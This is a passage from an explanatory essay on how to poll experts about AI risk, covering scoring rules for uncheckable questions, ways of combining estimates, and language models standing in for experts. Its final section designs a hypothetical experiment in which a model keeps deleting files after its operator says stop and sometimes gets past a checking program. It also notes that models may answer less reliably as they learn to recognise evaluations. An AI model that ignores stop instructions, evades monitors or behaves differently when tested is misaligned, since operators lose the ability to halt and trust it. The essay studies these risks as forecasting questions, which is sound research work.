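Organisers could separate learning from conformity by randomly splitting a panel into two groups, then showing one group only the other panellists' estimates and the other group only their reasons. If the group that saw only estimates changed its answers as much as the group that saw only reasons, most of the change would probably be conformity. Including questions with checkable answers would also show whether the experts had become more accurate as well as more alike in their answers.

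### Rewards for questions nobody can check

When nobody will learn the true answer, organisers can't reward people for being right, but they can still compare respondents with one another. Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed one method, the Bayesian truth serum, in 2004. Each person gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. They earn points for accurate predictions, and also for choosing an answer that turns out to be more common than the group predicted. The points for an answer are roughly

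ln(actual share / typical predicted share)

If 30% of engineers say that a superintelligence would override its programmers, and the typical prediction was that 20% would say so, each engineer who gave that answer scores ln(1.5), or about 0.41. Each engineer who gave the other answer scores about −0.13. Under Prelec's assumptions, honest answers have the highest expected score, because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence that others hold it and so expect it to be more common than the group predicts.

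Nane and Cooke point out that scoring rules can reward honesty without rewarding quality. Under the usual rules, a forecaster who gives heads a 50% chance on each of 100 coin tosses gets the same total score whether heads comes up 50 times or 100. The truth serum can likewise reward an engineer who is honest but mistaken.

In 2017 Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy used the same two questions to choose an answer. Asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people wrongly say yes. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg expect most others to get it wrong, so "no" is more common than the group predicts. The method chooses this "surprisingly popular" answer, which is correct here even if most people said yes.

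The 2022 survey of NLP researchers collected the data needed to find "surprisingly popular" answers, which are those more common than respondents predicted. Far fewer respondents than predicted had faith in scaling, so "no" was the surprisingly popular answer to that question. But when people guess that opinion is split about evenly, as many in that survey seem to have done, almost any large majority will be bigger than predicted, and the method will simply pick the majority's answer.

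Reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, rewards forecasters for predicting the median forecast of another group that they can't consult. If both groups are careful, working out the truth may be the best way to predict what the other will say. But a forecaster who puts a risk at 30% and expects the other group's median to be 3% earns most by predicting 3%.

All three methods depend on knowledge that somebody in the group already has. Some of the people asked about the capital of Pennsylvania knew it, but nobody has seen a superintelligence respond to its programmers' objections. If engineers have all accepted the same mistaken argument, they can answer honestly and predict one another's answers perfectly but still be wrong.

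### Combining the answers

The rule for combining answers can change a poll's result even when the answers stay the same. For the estimates 1%, 2%, 5%, 12% and 80%, a third option besides the median (5%) and the mean (20%) is the geometric mean of the odds. To calculate it, we convert each probability p to odds of p/(1 − p), multiply the five odds together, take the fifth root and convert the result back:

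(1/99 × 2/98 × 5/95 × 12/88 × 80/20)^(1/5) ≈ 0.090, or a probability of 8.3%

| Estimates | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 2%, 5%, 12%, 80% | 5% | 20% | 8.3% |
| The same, but 1% becomes one in a million | 5% | 19.8% | 1.4% |
| The same, but 80% becomes 99% | 5% | 23.8% | 14.6% |

The median ignores how extreme the outer answers are. The mean is sensitive to very high estimates of a rare event, but very low ones barely change it. The geometric mean of odds responds to both, so it suits a group whose members can tell 1% from one in a million, which most people probably can't. A single answer of 0% reduces it to zero. At least one in twenty respondents to the 2023 ESPAI's general question about extinction or disempowerment answered 0%, so to use this method the organisers would have had to replace the zeros with some small number, and the result would have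 depended on the number they chose.

Taking the geometric mean of the odds is also different from taking the geometric mean of the probabilities. Colson and Cooke give the example of 0.01 and 0.99, whose ordinary mean is 0.5 and whose geometric mean is about 0.1. If these are two experts' probabilities for a disaster, the geometric mean of the probabilities gives about a 10% chance that it happens and also about a 10% chance that it doesn't. The geometric mean of the odds gives 50% for both.

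All these rules assume that the experts' evidence largely overlaps. Suppose five experts began at even odds, and each then saw a different, independent piece of evidence that lowered their estimate to 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Together, the evidence justifies odds of 1 to 1,024, or about 0.1%, but every rule in the table would give 20%. Pollsters can't tell how much the evidence overlaps unless they ask the experts for their reasons.

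### Scarce experts and language models

Jackson and colleagues held a workshop on AI risk modelling with 22 specialists. The participants valued human experts most but said very few people know enough about both a field such as virology and how AI systems work. They thought good general forecasters might partly fill the gap, but left open whether such forecasters could judge, for example, how much a particular model helps with one step of a cyberattack.

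Language models are a possible substitute for human experts. They are cheap and always available, and in some studies their estimates correlate closely with those of experts. But a close correlation doesn't prove that the models' estimates are accurate. A model whose estimates were all ten times the experts' would still correlate perfectly with them. Experts also often disagree with one another, so it isn't clear whose answers a model should match.

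Jackson and colleagues also warn of circularity when a model gives the estimate, because it is the same kind of system as the one being assessed. It may share that system's weaknesses, and models' answers may become less trustworthy as they get better at recognising evaluations. Policymakers may also be less willing to rely on models than on people, even if the models forecast better. Jackson and colleagues suggest combining models' estimates with human oversight.

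One advantage of using language models in Cooke's method is that they can answer many test questions without fatigue. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to a panel of language models answering exam questions. The panel got 85.85% right with five test questions per subject and 87.42% with fifty. The gain is small and comes from questions with known answers, so it is weak evidence about how well models would judge a superintelligence.

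Jackson and colleagues think that risk modellers rely so heavily on expert estimates partly because existing tests measure what AI systems can do but not how often that leads to harm. Better experiments would reduce how much experts have to guess.

### A poll of engineers about one claim

Suppose a pollster wants to know what engineers' opinions are worth on the claim that AI models carry on when their operators tell them to stop. As it stands, the claim could refer to any model and any task, so the first job is to make it specific. The question might read:

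"Researchers will test the publicly available model that scores highest on a named index on 1 June 2027. They will give it control of a computer and ask it to free up disk space. Once it has started deleting files, the operator will write, 'Stop. Don't delete anything else.' In what percentage of 1,000 runs will the model try to delete at least one more file?"

A pollster can invite a random sample from a list of working engineers, not just those who publish papers, and ask each for a median estimate and a 90% range. To check for framing effects, the pollster can give a random half of the engineers a second wording of the questions.

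The engineers also answer a separate question about each link in the chain. One of them might give these medians:

| Link | Median |
|---|---|
| The model fails to register the message | 5% |
| It carries on, given that it has registered the message | 2% |
| A separate checking program fails to stop it, given that it carries on | 10% |

If the model always carries on when it fails to register the message, these answers imply that it tries to delete another file in 5% + 95% × 2%, or 6.9%, of runs. It gets past the checking program in a tenth of those, or 0.69% of all runs. If the same engineer answered 3% to the main question, that conflicts with the 0.69%, and the pollsters should show the engineer both figures and ask which one the engineer trusts more.

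Next, the pollster adds 15 to 20 test questions in the same format, about experiments that several laboratories have finished but not yet published. The engineers also explain their main answer and say whether they have ever run such an experiment. In a second round, half of them see the group's reasons and the other half see only its numbers. Before the model comes out, the pollster publishes the forecasts and the rule for combining them, with and without Cooke's weights. The pollster should keep the exact scenario secret until the test is over, so that developers can't train their models on it. To prove later that nobody changed the scenario, the pollster can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the text.

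An independent team then runs the experiment. Suppose the engineers' combined range was 1% to 9%, and the model tries to delete another file in 14% of runs. According to the logs, it failed to register the message in 2% of runs and registered it but carried on in about 12% of the rest. The engineers overestimated how often the model would miss an instruction and underestimated how often it would ignore one. Their critics could not have learned this from a poll that asked only whether AI is dangerous. Pollsters can also use the result as a test question in the next poll.

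The pollster can still ask about a superintelligence, as a separate question with "I can't say" among the answers. It would help to ask it twice before the experiment, first telling the engineers to assume that the model nearly always stops, then that it often carries on. Engineers who give very different answers are treating today's models as evidence about a superintelligence, and they should revise their opinion once they see the result. If most of them give the same answer both times, the experiment won't settle their disagreement, and the pollster will know this before anyone pays for it.
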